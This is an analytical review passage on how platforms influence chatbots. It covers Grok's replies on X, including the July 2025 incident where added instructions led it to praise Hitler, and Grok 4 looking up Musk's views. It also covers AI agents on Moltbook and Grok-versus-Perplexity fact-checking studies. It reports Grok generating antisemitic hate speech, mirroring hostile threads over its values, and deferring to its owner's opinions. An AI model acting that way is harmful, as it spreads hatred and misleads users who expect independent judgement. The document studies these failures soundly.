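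About half of the calls to Grok came from deep within a thread, and only about 6 percent started a new one. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 20 percent started a thread in a sample from earlier that year, March to May, though that sample covered all languages. Mei and colleagues found that people who tagged Grok deep in a thread were more likely to want a fact-check or support for an argument, while those who started a thread with it more often wanted an opinion or something creative.

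Mei and colleagues used a language model to assign each interaction one of ten roles. Grok was an "oracle" that simply supplied information in 34.6 percent of interactions, an "advocate" for the user's side in 19.4 percent, an "adversary" whose answer the user disputed in 12.2 percent, and a "truth arbiter" in 11.2 percent. The last three roles all involve some kind of dispute, and together they account for over two-fifths of interactions. When two people are arguing, a chatbot that shifts its tone or opinion toward one of them often moves away from the other.

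Grok's role also varied with who was asking. Its role was advocate in 31.4 percent of interactions with people whose profiles were about political conflict, and creative partner in 33.9 percent of interactions with people whose profiles were about AI and ethics. These differences probably come from what people asked for, so they don't show that Grok had adopted the outlook of either group.

Two of the researchers also read 1,002 interactions closely and saw little sycophancy. Grok often defended its answers when users pushed back, though it apologised and changed its position when it found it had made a mistake. Some users attacked it as left-wing or a mouthpiece of the mainstream media because it rejected their conspiracy theories. In accommodation theory, this would count as maintenance, at least for judgements. But the researchers did not count how often Grok gave in, and their sample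 starts five weeks after an incident in which Grok had done the reverse.

### July 2025

On 4 July 2025, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, announced that the company had "improved @Grok significantly". According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, xAI also changed the account's published system prompt that weekend. One new instruction was not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them.

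On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the new line about political incorrectness that day. xAI also switched off the account's replies in the afternoon. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Many observers, including Willison, suspected that the removed line had caused the behaviour.

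A few days later, a long explanation appeared on the @grok account. TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) judged that the posts were an official statement from xAI and not generated text. Generated text would be poor evidence, because a chatbot can make up a plausible story about its own behaviour. A Dutch web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces the whole thread, and its main passages match those in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

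According to xAI, the cause was an update to the software that prepares the model's context. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the account at 3:13 p.m. the next day. The company said the underlying language model had not changed and its other Grok services were unaffected.

xAI then looked for the instructions responsible by running ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the problem goes away. It blamed three instructions:

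- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", be engaging, and not repeat information already in the post.

xAI said these lines made Grok put being engaging above its core values. The line about tone made it follow earlier posts in the thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

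The three lines may have been worse together than separately. A model that has to match a hateful post's tone without repeating its content must write something new in that tone. If it also has permission to offend, it has less reason to refuse. This would explain why Grok's replies went further than the echoes users got from Tay with "repeat after me". Each hateful reply would also have become part of the thread, leaving more hate for the next reply to match. The experiments by Blevins and colleagues are consistent with this explanation.

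The instructions also undermined the ranking that places the developer's authority above a stranger's. A system prompt normally limits how much a stranger's post can influence a model, but this one instructed the model to take its tone from the post.

xAI says it deleted the instructions, changed the surrounding software and re-ran the posts and threads that had caused the trouble. It also says it normally tests the account's prompt against the range of personas found on X before a release. The faulty update came through other code, so it may have bypassed those tests.

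### How much the explanation covers

The timing supports xAI's account. Grok's behaviour changed within hours of the update and improved after the company removed the instructions. If the weights stayed the same throughout, the change was situational adaptation. xAI's statement is also much more informative than Microsoft's statement about Tay. But xAI did not publish its ablation results, and it had an obvious interest in finding a cause it could remove.

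Outsiders could not check the instructions against xAI's public records either. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published prompt history. This is consistent with xAI's statement that other code had added the old instructions, but it means that a published prompt may leave out some of what the model receives.

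The published line about political incorrectness could still have contributed. But Neumann and colleagues show that xAI soon put back a similar line, on 12 July, which allowed Grok to be politically incorrect in a "well substantiated" way. If there was no second outbreak, that permission was probably not enough to cause one by itself.

Two details fit the explanation less well. Engadget reported that Grok made some of its Nazi references unprompted. Copying a thread's tone would not explain those, though the permission to offend might. TechCrunch reported that Grok was criticising Hollywood's "Jewish executives" soon after 4 July. If any of those posts came before the update on the night of 7 July, the update can't have caused them.

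The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a system prompt could be the whole explanation, because a small change to the prompt does not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. On this view, the instructions exposed a weakness in Grok's post-training. This is compatible with xAI's account, since the model could produce antisemitic replies all along and the instructions made them much more likely. Giving the same instructions and threads to several companies' models could separate the two causes. If only Grok produced hateful replies, its post-training would be the main problem.

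Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that Grok's replies did not surprise him, because developers initially train language models on unfiltered online data. This helps explain how a model becomes able to write such replies, but it applies to nearly every large model. The incident doesn't show that Grok learned this from X posts in its training data. Antisemitic text exists all over the web, and the model had the same training before, during and after those 16 hours.

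The incident also doesn't show that Grok had converged on the discourse culture of X as a whole, since most of X's users do not praise Hitler. Grok was instructed to match the thread it was in, so the people who tagged it most provocatively had the most influence. The theory's term "overaccommodation" fits many of the replies, because Grok went further than most people would in the same thread. It fits less well when users wanted exactly these replies. Some of those users demanded the return of "MechaHitler" after the fix, so training on their approval could have made a temporary failure last.

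### A million tweets, 366 toxic replies

In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1,098,394 tweets from 182,707 conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025. They ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, which flagged 366 of them, or 0.09 percent. That implies about 400,000 replies in total.

Of the flagged replies, 150 were obscene, 63 were insults, 36 were sexually explicit and 117 were more generally toxic. Three annotators read all 366 to see what had led to them. Users had usually prompted the toxic replies. Some had asked Grok to play a character or write in a coarse style, and others had sworn at it and got an answer in similar language. Grok had adopted the user's style but not necessarily their views, since some of the answers to users who swore were otherwise ordinary factual explanations.

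Migliarini and colleagues did not measure how common this mirroring was. Their data could be used to calculate a one-directional score for swearing, which is the rate at which Grok swears in replies to people who swear minus the rate across all its replies. Suppose those rates were 1 percent and 0.05 percent. The score would be only 0.01 − 0.0005 = 0.0095, even though Grok would be 20 times as likely as usual to swear when replying to someone who swears. For behaviour this rare, the ratio is more informative than the difference.

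Grok would probably mirror users more than the chatbots Kou and colleagues tested, because xAI's instructions sometimes encouraged mirroring. Besides the old line about tone, xAI at one point in July 2025 described Grok as "okay with vulgarity" in its ordinary prompt.

The classifier flagged none of the replies as an identity attack, its category for hatred toward a group. This is surprising because the period includes 8 July, but the worst posts were most likely gone by the time Migliarini and colleagues collected the data. They warn that X may have already removed serious failures, so the true rate of toxicity is probably higher than 0.09 percent.

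The sample from that day was also small. In July, the researchers collected about 150 conversations for every six hours, half their usual number. The faulty update was active from 06:00 to 22:13 UTC, which overlaps three of these six-hour blocks, so the dataset should contain at most about 450 conversations from that time. At the rate Mei and colleagues measured in the autumn, Grok would have posted more than 200,000 replies in 16 hours. If 1 percent of the sampled conversations had contained an antisemitic reply, the dataset would have included four or five such conversations, even before any deletions.

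The labelling method could have hidden a few more. Each reply received only one label, and the software checked for identity attacks last, after obscenity, threats and insults. A reply that scored 0.7 for obscenity and 0.95 for identity attack would count only as obscene. The annotators would probably have noticed a large number of such cases. But they read only flagged replies, so they would not have seen a calmly worded antisemitic reply that scored below the 0.9 toxicity threshold.

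The dataset may not represent typical replies either. Grok's replies in it received 38.8 likes on average, compared with 0.78 in the sample from Mei and colleagues, where three-quarters had none. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour busy or controversial threads. A rude reply that hardly anyone saw may therefore have been less likely to be included.

Within the same conversation, Grok's replies got 8.3 percent fewer likes and 37.5 percent fewer answers than people's replies. These figures suggest that X's public likes would be a weak reward for training Grok, because a few popular replies would supply most of the signal.

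### When the platform arrives through search

Search can bring a platform's posts into the context even if they aren't in the user's thread. Sometimes this only affects the facts in a reply. In one conversation in @GrokSet, a user asked about the black market for guns in Ontario, and Grok based part of its answer on what people on X were saying about that market. Whether this makes a reply better or worse depends on which posts the search finds.

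Search can also influence a model's stated opinions and its idea of itself, as happened with Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025. These cases come from the chat version of Grok, not from the account that replies in threads. When Willison demanded a one-word answer about whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Other users got similar results with questions about abortion and immigration.

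The system prompt contained no instruction to look up Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the wording of the question affected whether Grok did so. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok consulted a range of sources and compared the arguments. It also didn't look up Musk's views when someone asked for the best type of mango.

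According to Willison, Grok used Musk's views as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI confirmed most of this on 15 July. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to match the company's position. The text came from X, but Grok was converging on the views of one very powerful user, which other X users may not share.

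According to the same statement, Grok 4 searched the internet when people asked for its surname, because it doesn't have one. It found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and answered with that name. The @grok account had made the original posts the day before Grok 4's release, while running an earlier model. The name passed from one model to the other through people's posts about it, without anyone training the new model on it.

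Live search makes a new conversation a less reliable test for a lasting change in the model, because the model may retrieve the platform's material again on its own. Someone who asked Grok 4 for its surname in several new conversations could have got the same answer each time and concluded that the name was stored in its weights. To rule out search as the source, a researcher has to turn it off as well as start a new conversation.

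xAI first dealt with both problems by changing the prompt. One new line said that responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For questions about Grok's identity or preferences, another told it not to trust other people's posts and to avoid searching. A version of the prompt reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025) also told Grok to reject any vulgar earlier replies of its own that turned up in search results.

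The company also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model. If the fix worked, Grok should stop looking for Musk's opinions even without the new lines.

Another of xAI's edits went in the opposite direction. Neumann and colleagues show that on 15 July xAI deleted an instruction telling the @grok account never to "parrot the crap from context". That instruction directly addressed the July failure. xAI may have found that the instruction caused other problems, or that its software changes had made it unnecessary.

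### Grok since the incident

xAI promised to publish the account's new prompt, but users still have no reliable way to know when its instructions change. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a sudden shift in the web version of Grok 4 in autumn 2025. The study scored how far Grok endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudoscience. In October, the scores from the web version ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33.2. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75. The version that programmers use averaged 24.8 both times, which suggests that the company had changed the web version's instructions or settings and not the model itself. xAI had announced no such change. Again, this was not the account that answers in threads, so its replies may not have shifted in the same way.

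The company's newer product, Grok Bot, is also separate from the @grok account. GadgetBond's *Grok Bot now works with X* (2026) describes an agent that can carry out tasks on X, such as summarising a user's bookmarks. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent will also use other companies' models. A reply from Grok Bot may therefore reveal nothing about how xAI trained Grok.

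Mei, Migliarini, Bobek and their colleagues collected samples of @grok's replies that all end in 2025. The samples cover older models than Grok 4.5 and 4.6, and probably different instructions, so the rates of mirroring, toxicity and sycophancy may have changed considerably by late 2026.

By then, X was also using Grok to help decide which posts people see. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the code X has released for its main feed. Since 2025, the feed has used Grok to label posts, filter out unsafe or unwanted ones and help rank the rest. X has not released the model's weights or its prompts for these tasks. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the code depends on something X has not published. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it released.

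Grok's role in the feed makes convergence harder to measure. Suppose Grok labels sarcastic posts as high quality and the feed shows them to more people. Users who want attention might then write more sarcastic posts. Grok's replies would resemble the platform's posts more closely, even though Grok had not changed. To detect this, researchers would need to compare Grok's replies with both a random sample of posts and the posts the feed promotes.

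## AI agents on Moltbook: a platform's influence without training

xAI trains Grok on posts from X, so any resemblance between Grok and the platform may come partly from training. The AI agents on Moltbook make it possible to study a platform's influence apart from training. Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Its rules allow only AI agents to post, comment and vote, while humans can watch. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February.

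The agents run on ordinary language models, and posting on Moltbook doesn't retrain those models. If an agent starts to talk like the other agents, the influence must have come through its context, its stored notes or its owner, unless the owner has switched it to a different model.

### What an agent reads before it posts

Most of the agents use OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the owner's computer and lets a language model carry out tasks. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner connects it to Moltbook by installing a set of instructions for the site. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Since 5 February, the instructed interval has been 30 minutes.

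In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inspected everything that one agent's model receives. Before the model saw any posts, its context already held about 25,300 tokens. The system prompt took up 9,600, descriptions of the agent's tools 8,000, information about its activity on Moltbook 3,750, files about its identity and set-up 3,430, and the checklist 500. A 200-token post would make up less than 0.8 percent of the total. The identity files come early, where models tend to give text more weight, and contain lines such as "Have opinions" and "You're becoming someone".

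OpenClaw discards what an agent has read on Moltbook after each session, unless the agent writes it into its notes. Dube and colleagues conclude that apparent learning between agents is mostly a short-lived effect of context, which would make it situational adaptation. A saved note could let a post influence later sessions, but deleting the note would end that influence.

The evidence about memory is more convincing than the token count, because a text's share of the context is a poor guide to its influence. The checklist takes up only 2 percent of the context, yet it is why the agent visits the site. xAI blamed only three instructions for Grok's antisemitic replies. But the evidence about memory comes from the one agent that Dube and colleagues inspected, and other agents may save far more of what they read.

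### Shared patterns and stubborn individuals

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, describe agents that converge on their communities' norms. They collected about a million posts and three million comments by 148,335 agents from Moltbook's first month. Within each of the 189 submolts (topic forums) that had at least 100 posts, they grouped posts with similar meanings, which produced 861 groups in total. A language model read the ten most typical posts in each group and judged whether they followed a clear norm. It identified at least one group with a clear norm in 130 submolts (68.8 percent).

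The researchers also compared what agents wrote with their profile descriptions, which the study treats as their personas. They turned each text into a vector and calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Among agents active for at least a week, the running average fell from 0.509 after the first day to 0.476 after the seventh. The median was 0.491 when the researchers paired content with other agents' descriptions at random, so the agents' posts had little to do with their own descriptions even at the start.

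A profile description is also a weak substitute for a persona. Most are short taglines, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62 percent of agents describe themselves as related to AI or technology. An agent whose posts drift from its tagline may be moving toward the platform's culture or just writing about something else.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for change in individual agents by comparing the average meaning of each agent's earlier and later posts. They included every agent with at least ten posts. The differences were modest and had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the platform's overall average as toward it. The most active agents changed least, but this may partly be because averages over more posts are less noisy.

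They then tested whether commenting on a post changed what an agent wrote afterwards. They measured whether the agent's 20 posts after the comment were more similar to the post it had commented on than its 20 posts before the comment were. As a baseline, they did the same with random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. The average change was about zero in both cases, whether they measured similarity in meaning or in word sequences.

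These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A forum can have recurring patterns from its first day even if no member changes how it writes. The commenting test would also miss an agent that adapts within a comment and then returns to its usual style, as we would expect if the effect comes from context.

Agents show some signs of adapting within threads. In the *MoltNet* data, 13.7 percent of the comments under hostile posts were hostile too, compared with 3.6 percent under other posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled about 3 percent of all posts and comments as toxic, but 29.8 percent of toxic comments were replies to toxic posts. They describe this as low agreement, but it is almost ten times the overall toxicity rate. Topic must explain some of this difference, because political posts and comments were toxic much more often than others. Still, both results fit the earlier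 evidence that a thread can affect a model's replies without changing the model.

Agents also have few regular partners to adapt to. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that exchanges were mostly one-way on Moltbook and far more often mutual on Reddit.

### Norm, template or script

Members of a community expect others to follow its norms and object when someone breaks them, so repetition alone doesn't show that a norm exists. Much of the repetition on Moltbook was copying. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 34.1 percent of messages in the first three and a half days were exact duplicates. The most common one appeared 2,623 times, and several others promoted cryptocurrencies. Messages that weren't exact duplicates had few words in common, which suggests that agents or their owners were copying templates without adapting them.

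One cryptocurrency scheme, mbc-20, accounts for 57.2 percent of the posts in *MoltNet*. Agents took part by posting a line of code that claimed tokens. On 9 February, they published 356,389 of these posts, 96 percent of that day's total. The researchers used the posts to check their language-model judge, which recognised them almost perfectly. This shows that the judge can spot a template, but a script posting the same line thousands of times would also pass as a norm. The threshold was also low, since a whole submolt counted as having norms if it had one group of similar posts, and the ten most typical posts in a group are bound to be alike. A useful comparison would be to shuffle posts between submolts and see how many submolts still seemed to have norms.

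Objections are better evidence. *MoltNet* includes 886 posts that discussed the token scheme in submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of them were complaints. One agent wrote that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of the token posts. But people often complain about spam online, so a model could have learned to do this from its pretraining data. Complaints also appeared in half of the 60 submolts that discussed the scheme but had received none of its posts, so the agents there don't seem to have been defending a local custom. Agents rarely used votes to object. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments.

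Agents may also sound alike because they run on the same few models and follow the same checklist. Some posts may come from scripts or people instead. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that four accounts produced 32 percent of the comments in the first two weeks. It also cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts were behind 1.5 million registered agents. A flaw in the site let people post directly as any agent.

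Li used the timing of posts to try to distinguish autonomous agents from those prompted by their owners. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of 0. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent had a coefficient below 0.5, which Li classified as autonomous, and 54.8 percent had one above 1, which Li classified as influenced by humans.

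The first figure is probably too low. If an agent checks the site at perfectly regular intervals and posts after each check with probability *p*, its score would be about √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts after half of its checks would score about 0.71, which Li's method would class as ambiguous. It would have to post after more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous.

The second figure is also uncertain, because scripts can post at irregular times. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active lasting accounts, but the posts and comments came in bursts too rapid for a person to have written them. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public records alone can't show how far the agents acted on their own. Researchers can also ask the owners, and the interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) included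 a question about whether owners had changed how they guide their agents.

### What agents did after a popular post

Upvotes on Moltbook don't change an agent's weights, unlike votes that developers use as a training reward. Upvotes could still affect an agent's behavior if the agent sees its scores, or if its owner edits the agent's files in response.

*MoltNet* reports that agents posted more after their most upvoted post, especially those with high karma (a running total of the approval an agent has received). On average, agents with the most karma made about 60 percent of their posts after their most upvoted one, compared with about 35 percent for agents near the middle of the karma ranking.

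Chance alone would produce much of this pattern. If an agent has *n* posts and each is equally likely to be the most popular, on average (*n* − 1)/2*n* of its posts will come after that one, or 33 percent for an agent with three posts and 45 percent for one with ten. Only the figures above 50 percent need another explanation. Early posts may have had less competition, which would tend to make an agent's most popular post one of its first. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90 to 32 percent after 5 February, as the number of posts rose sharply.

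*MoltNet* also found that agents' posts became less similar to their profile descriptions after their most popular post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and it fell for 71 percent of the 9,214 agents. There was no control group, and similarity was falling over time anyway. The token scheme could also have contributed, since an agent that had a popular post in early February and then began claiming tokens would show a large fall in similarity regardless of its upvotes.

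Li, Li and Zhou used a better test. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of ten and picked out the three highest- and three lowest-scoring posts in each. They then measured whether the next block moved toward the successful posts and away from the unsuccessful ones. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled within each block. The real and shuffled results were almost the same, and both centred on zero, so the agents did not seem to be learning from the votes on their posts.

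Even this test may be weak. More than half of all posts on Moltbook received no upvotes, so in many blocks the "successful" and "unsuccessful" posts may have had the same score. Votes also seem to work differently from those on human forums. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that a discussion ten times as large received only about six times as many upvotes, while on Reddit upvotes grow roughly in proportion to discussion size.

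### When Moltbook changed the instructions

Moltbook changed its instructions several times in the first weeks, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing agents with each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues dated six changes from archived copies of the files and compared activity before and after each one. The table shows results for three.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
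| 8 February: limits on new agents | Actions on an agent's first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 14 February: no cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| | Cryptocurrency share of posts there | 40.5% | 35.7% |
| About 1 March: don't post just because time has passed | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |
| About 1 March: upvote what you enjoy | Comments with upvotes | 4.4% | 4.8% |
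| About 1 March: answer replies to your own posts first | Threads in which the author took part | 13.1% | 12.7% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits and explicit steps in the checklist change what agents do, while general advice does not. The limits on new agents had a large effect, but the 83 percent fall in cryptocurrency posts came mostly from a drop in posting overall. If cryptocurrency's share of posts had stayed at 40.5 percent, there would still have been only about 4,700 cryptocurrency posts a day.

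The drop after 1 March is also hard to interpret because the number of posts had more than doubled a few days earlier, after another change. Among the explicit steps, upvoting rose by less than half a percentage point and authors became no more likely to return to their own threads, though the data cover only a few days after the new checklist appeared. Every agent received the new instructions at about the same time, so there was no comparison group without them.

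The researchers say that the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same through all six changes, and they attribute both to the underlying models. This fits the idea that a persona depends more on the model than on the platform. But their before-and-after figures measure activity, votes and spam, so the evidence about tone is weaker.

### Sorting over a hundred days

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these studies to follow individual agents, suggests that Moltbook's communities can develop distinct ways of writing without changing how their members write. The researchers followed 42 submolts from late January to early May and calculated how similar the posts within each submolt were each week. Similarity rose significantly in 12 submolts and fell significantly in 8, so the increase was not general. On average it rose slightly,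 while posts across the platform became more varied.

The researchers also looked only at agents that had been active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. If agents were gradually learning their community's language, these agents should have converged most. But in most submolts they grew no more alike, and they did not converge significantly in any of the submolts that had become more uniform overall. In this they differed from the human forum members who gradually took on their community's language.

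Newcomers' first posts already resembled the submolt they appeared in, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other submolt. Agents whose posts were more typical of their submolt also stayed active slightly longer, averaging 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4 for the rest. Typical posts tended to score higher, and this link disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that communities attract agents that already write in a compatible way and then keep the ones that fit best.

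The finding about long-standing members is good evidence against gradual adaptation. The finding about newcomers has another possible explanation, since an agent may read a submolt's posts before writing its first one and then match them immediately, as GPT-4o did with users in its first reply. Some of the match is also bound to come from shared topics.

Li, Han and colleagues found that the agents' profile descriptions explained only 5.6 percent of the variation in the match. Even agents with generic descriptions fitted their chosen submolt better than a random one. The researchers take this as further support for attraction, but immediate adaptation would produce the same result. They couldn't see the agents' system prompts, which might have shown what each agent was like before it arrived.

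Randomly assigning copies of the same agent to submolts could separate the two explanations. If attraction is the only cause, the copies should write alike wherever they are. If they match their assigned submolts from the first post, they are adapting through context. Letting half of the copies save what they read would also test Dube and colleagues' prediction that agents with that kind of memory will learn from each other in a lasting way.

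## Separating the platform's influence from the developer's

The causes are harder to tell apart on X than on Moltbook because Elon Musk controls both the platform and the company that trains Grok and writes its instructions. If Grok's answers lean to the right, the cause could be X's posts, the threads it answers in, or a line an employee added to the system prompt.

### Four versions of one model

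The ideal experiment needs four versions of the same model. Two of them train on a platform's posts, and the other two train on the same amount of similar text from elsewhere. One version of each pair then answers messages on the platform, with its threads and search results in the context. The other answers the same messages without that material. Suppose the researchers count how many replies mock somebody, and get these invented results:

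| | Away from the platform | On the platform |
|---|---|---|
| No training on its posts | 4% | 10% |
| Training on its posts | 7% | 19% |

Away from the platform, training adds 3 points, which is a lasting change. Without the training, deployment adds 6 points, which is situational adaptation. If the two effects simply added up, the version with both would mock somebody in 4 + 3 + 6 = 13 percent of its replies. The actual figure is 19 percent, and the extra 6 points are the interaction:

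19 − 10 − 7 + 4 = 6

A positive interaction means that training on the posts made the model respond more strongly to the platform's threads. Measuring the interaction takes a lot of data. With 1,000 replies from each version, the margin of error would be about 2.2 points for the effect of deployment without training, but 3.7 points for the interaction.

A single instruction from the developer can invalidate this comparison. Suppose only the version with both training and deployment has a system prompt telling it to be witty, and that instruction accounts for 8 of its 19 percentage points. Without it, the figure would be 11 percent and the interaction would be 11 − 10 − 7 + 4 = −2. The apparent combined effect of the platform's posts and threads would have come entirely from the developer's instruction. Researchers therefore need to give all four versions the same system prompt, or use eight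 versions so that they can vary the instructions too.

### Where real chatbots fit

Nobody has run this experiment on a real platform, but some existing chatbots roughly fit the four cells.

| | On the platform | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the platform's posts | @grok on X | Grok through its API, the interface for programmers |
| No known training on them | @AskPerplexity on X; Truth Search AI on Truth Social | Perplexity's own website |

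Perplexity makes an AI search engine. Its account @AskPerplexity checks posts for X users much as @grok does, and The Quint's *Can We Depend on Grok or Perplexity to 'Fact-Check' Posts on X?* concluded that neither does it well. Perplexity's technology also runs the search tool on Truth Social, the social network owned by Donald Trump's media company.

Grok and Perplexity differ in developer, model, search engine and instructions as well as training data, so a difference in their behavior could have many causes. A more informative comparison is between each company's product on a platform and the same company's product elsewhere. For Grok, this comparison lacks a current version that never trained on X posts. The first versions came closest, but they are several generations old.

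### Two bots checking the same posts

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests from X users to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Such requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. Users' choice of bot differed by party. In posts about the paper, Rand reported that Republicans were 59 percent more likely to use Grok and Democrats were 16 percent more likely to use Perplexity.

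When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false. On 100 posts that human fact-checkers also rated, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time. With so few posts, the difference between the two bots could easily be due to chance.

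Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the @grok account did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Since xAI trained all these versions, this suggests that something about Grok's deployment on X made its verdicts worse. The cause could be the thread, the instructions, the need to answer briefly or an older model behind the account.

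The gap between the two versions of Grok may also be unreliable. A revised version of the paper, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), covers 188 posts. On these, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. The human figure fell by almost five points when the sample grew, so a difference of a few points between versions of Grok is weak evidence that X influenced the model.

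The ratings by party are more useful. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters had done in earlier research. If Grok had adopted the judgements of the people who use it most for fact-checks, it should have favoured Republicans. Grok might still have been more lenient toward Republicans than Perplexity was, but the pattern the bots share is better explained by both relying on similar evidence than by Grok adopting its users' judgements.

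Wack and Warren provide a rough check on whether deployment on X changes Perplexity's verdicts. They took 600 of Grok's answers from January and February 2026 and had a Perplexity model judge the same claims through its API. Its verdicts matched 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. These percentages leave out the claims that either model rated unclear, so they can't be compared directly with the 52.6 percent agreement between the two bots on X.

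The two studies give similar results if we leave out the less definite disagreements on X. Of the remaining cases, where the bots either agreed or flatly contradicted each other, 13.6/(52.6 + 13.6), or about 21 percent, were contradictions. In the later sample, Perplexity contradicted about 18 percent of Grok's clear verdicts. The posts and the models were different, and some of the agreement on X was probably about claims both bots found unclear. Still, Perplexity seems to have differed from Grok about equally often on and off the platform, so being on X probably had little effect on its factual judgements.

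A chatbot's reputation can be more partisan than its answers. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from either Grok or Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity.

### Truth Social's search tool

Truth Social released a test version of its Perplexity-powered search tool, Truth Search AI, on 6 August 2025. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) reports the most direct comparison, in which the outlet put seven questions to both Truth Social's tool and Perplexity's public website, including why Trump was impeached and whether he lost the 2020 election. The answers were mostly similar, but they had no sources in common. Fox News was the most frequent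 source, or the only one, for every answer on Truth Social. Perplexity's site cited a wider range, including Wikipedia, Reddit and NPR.

Perplexity said that any limit on the tool's sources would be Truth Social's choice. Whatever limits Truth Social set didn't make the tool agree with Trump. Harwell (2025) reports in *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* that the tool called tariffs a tax on Americans and said the 2020 election was not stolen. When asked who the best president was, it pointed to polls showing Barack Obama as the most popular living president and cited a Fox News article. The Independent reported in November that the tool was still disputing Trump's claims.

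The Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots in late 2025 and published the results in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* Truth Search came out as liberal on both scales of the political compass test and as "outsider left" on a Pew Research Center quiz. Its sources often had little to do with the question. For example, it cited articles about the January 6th Committee and the Chinese Communist Party when asked about public funding for broadcasters. Sources that irrelevant could hardly have influenced the answer, so giving a chatbot conservative sources affects its answers less than one might expect.

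These results suggest that a chatbot's judgements come more from the underlying model than from the platform. But Truth Search answers people in a search box and cites news articles, so it may never have been exposed to the way Truth Social's users talk to each other. The comparison mostly tests what happens when a platform's owner restricts a model's sources. None of these reports measured whether the tool's tone had changed.

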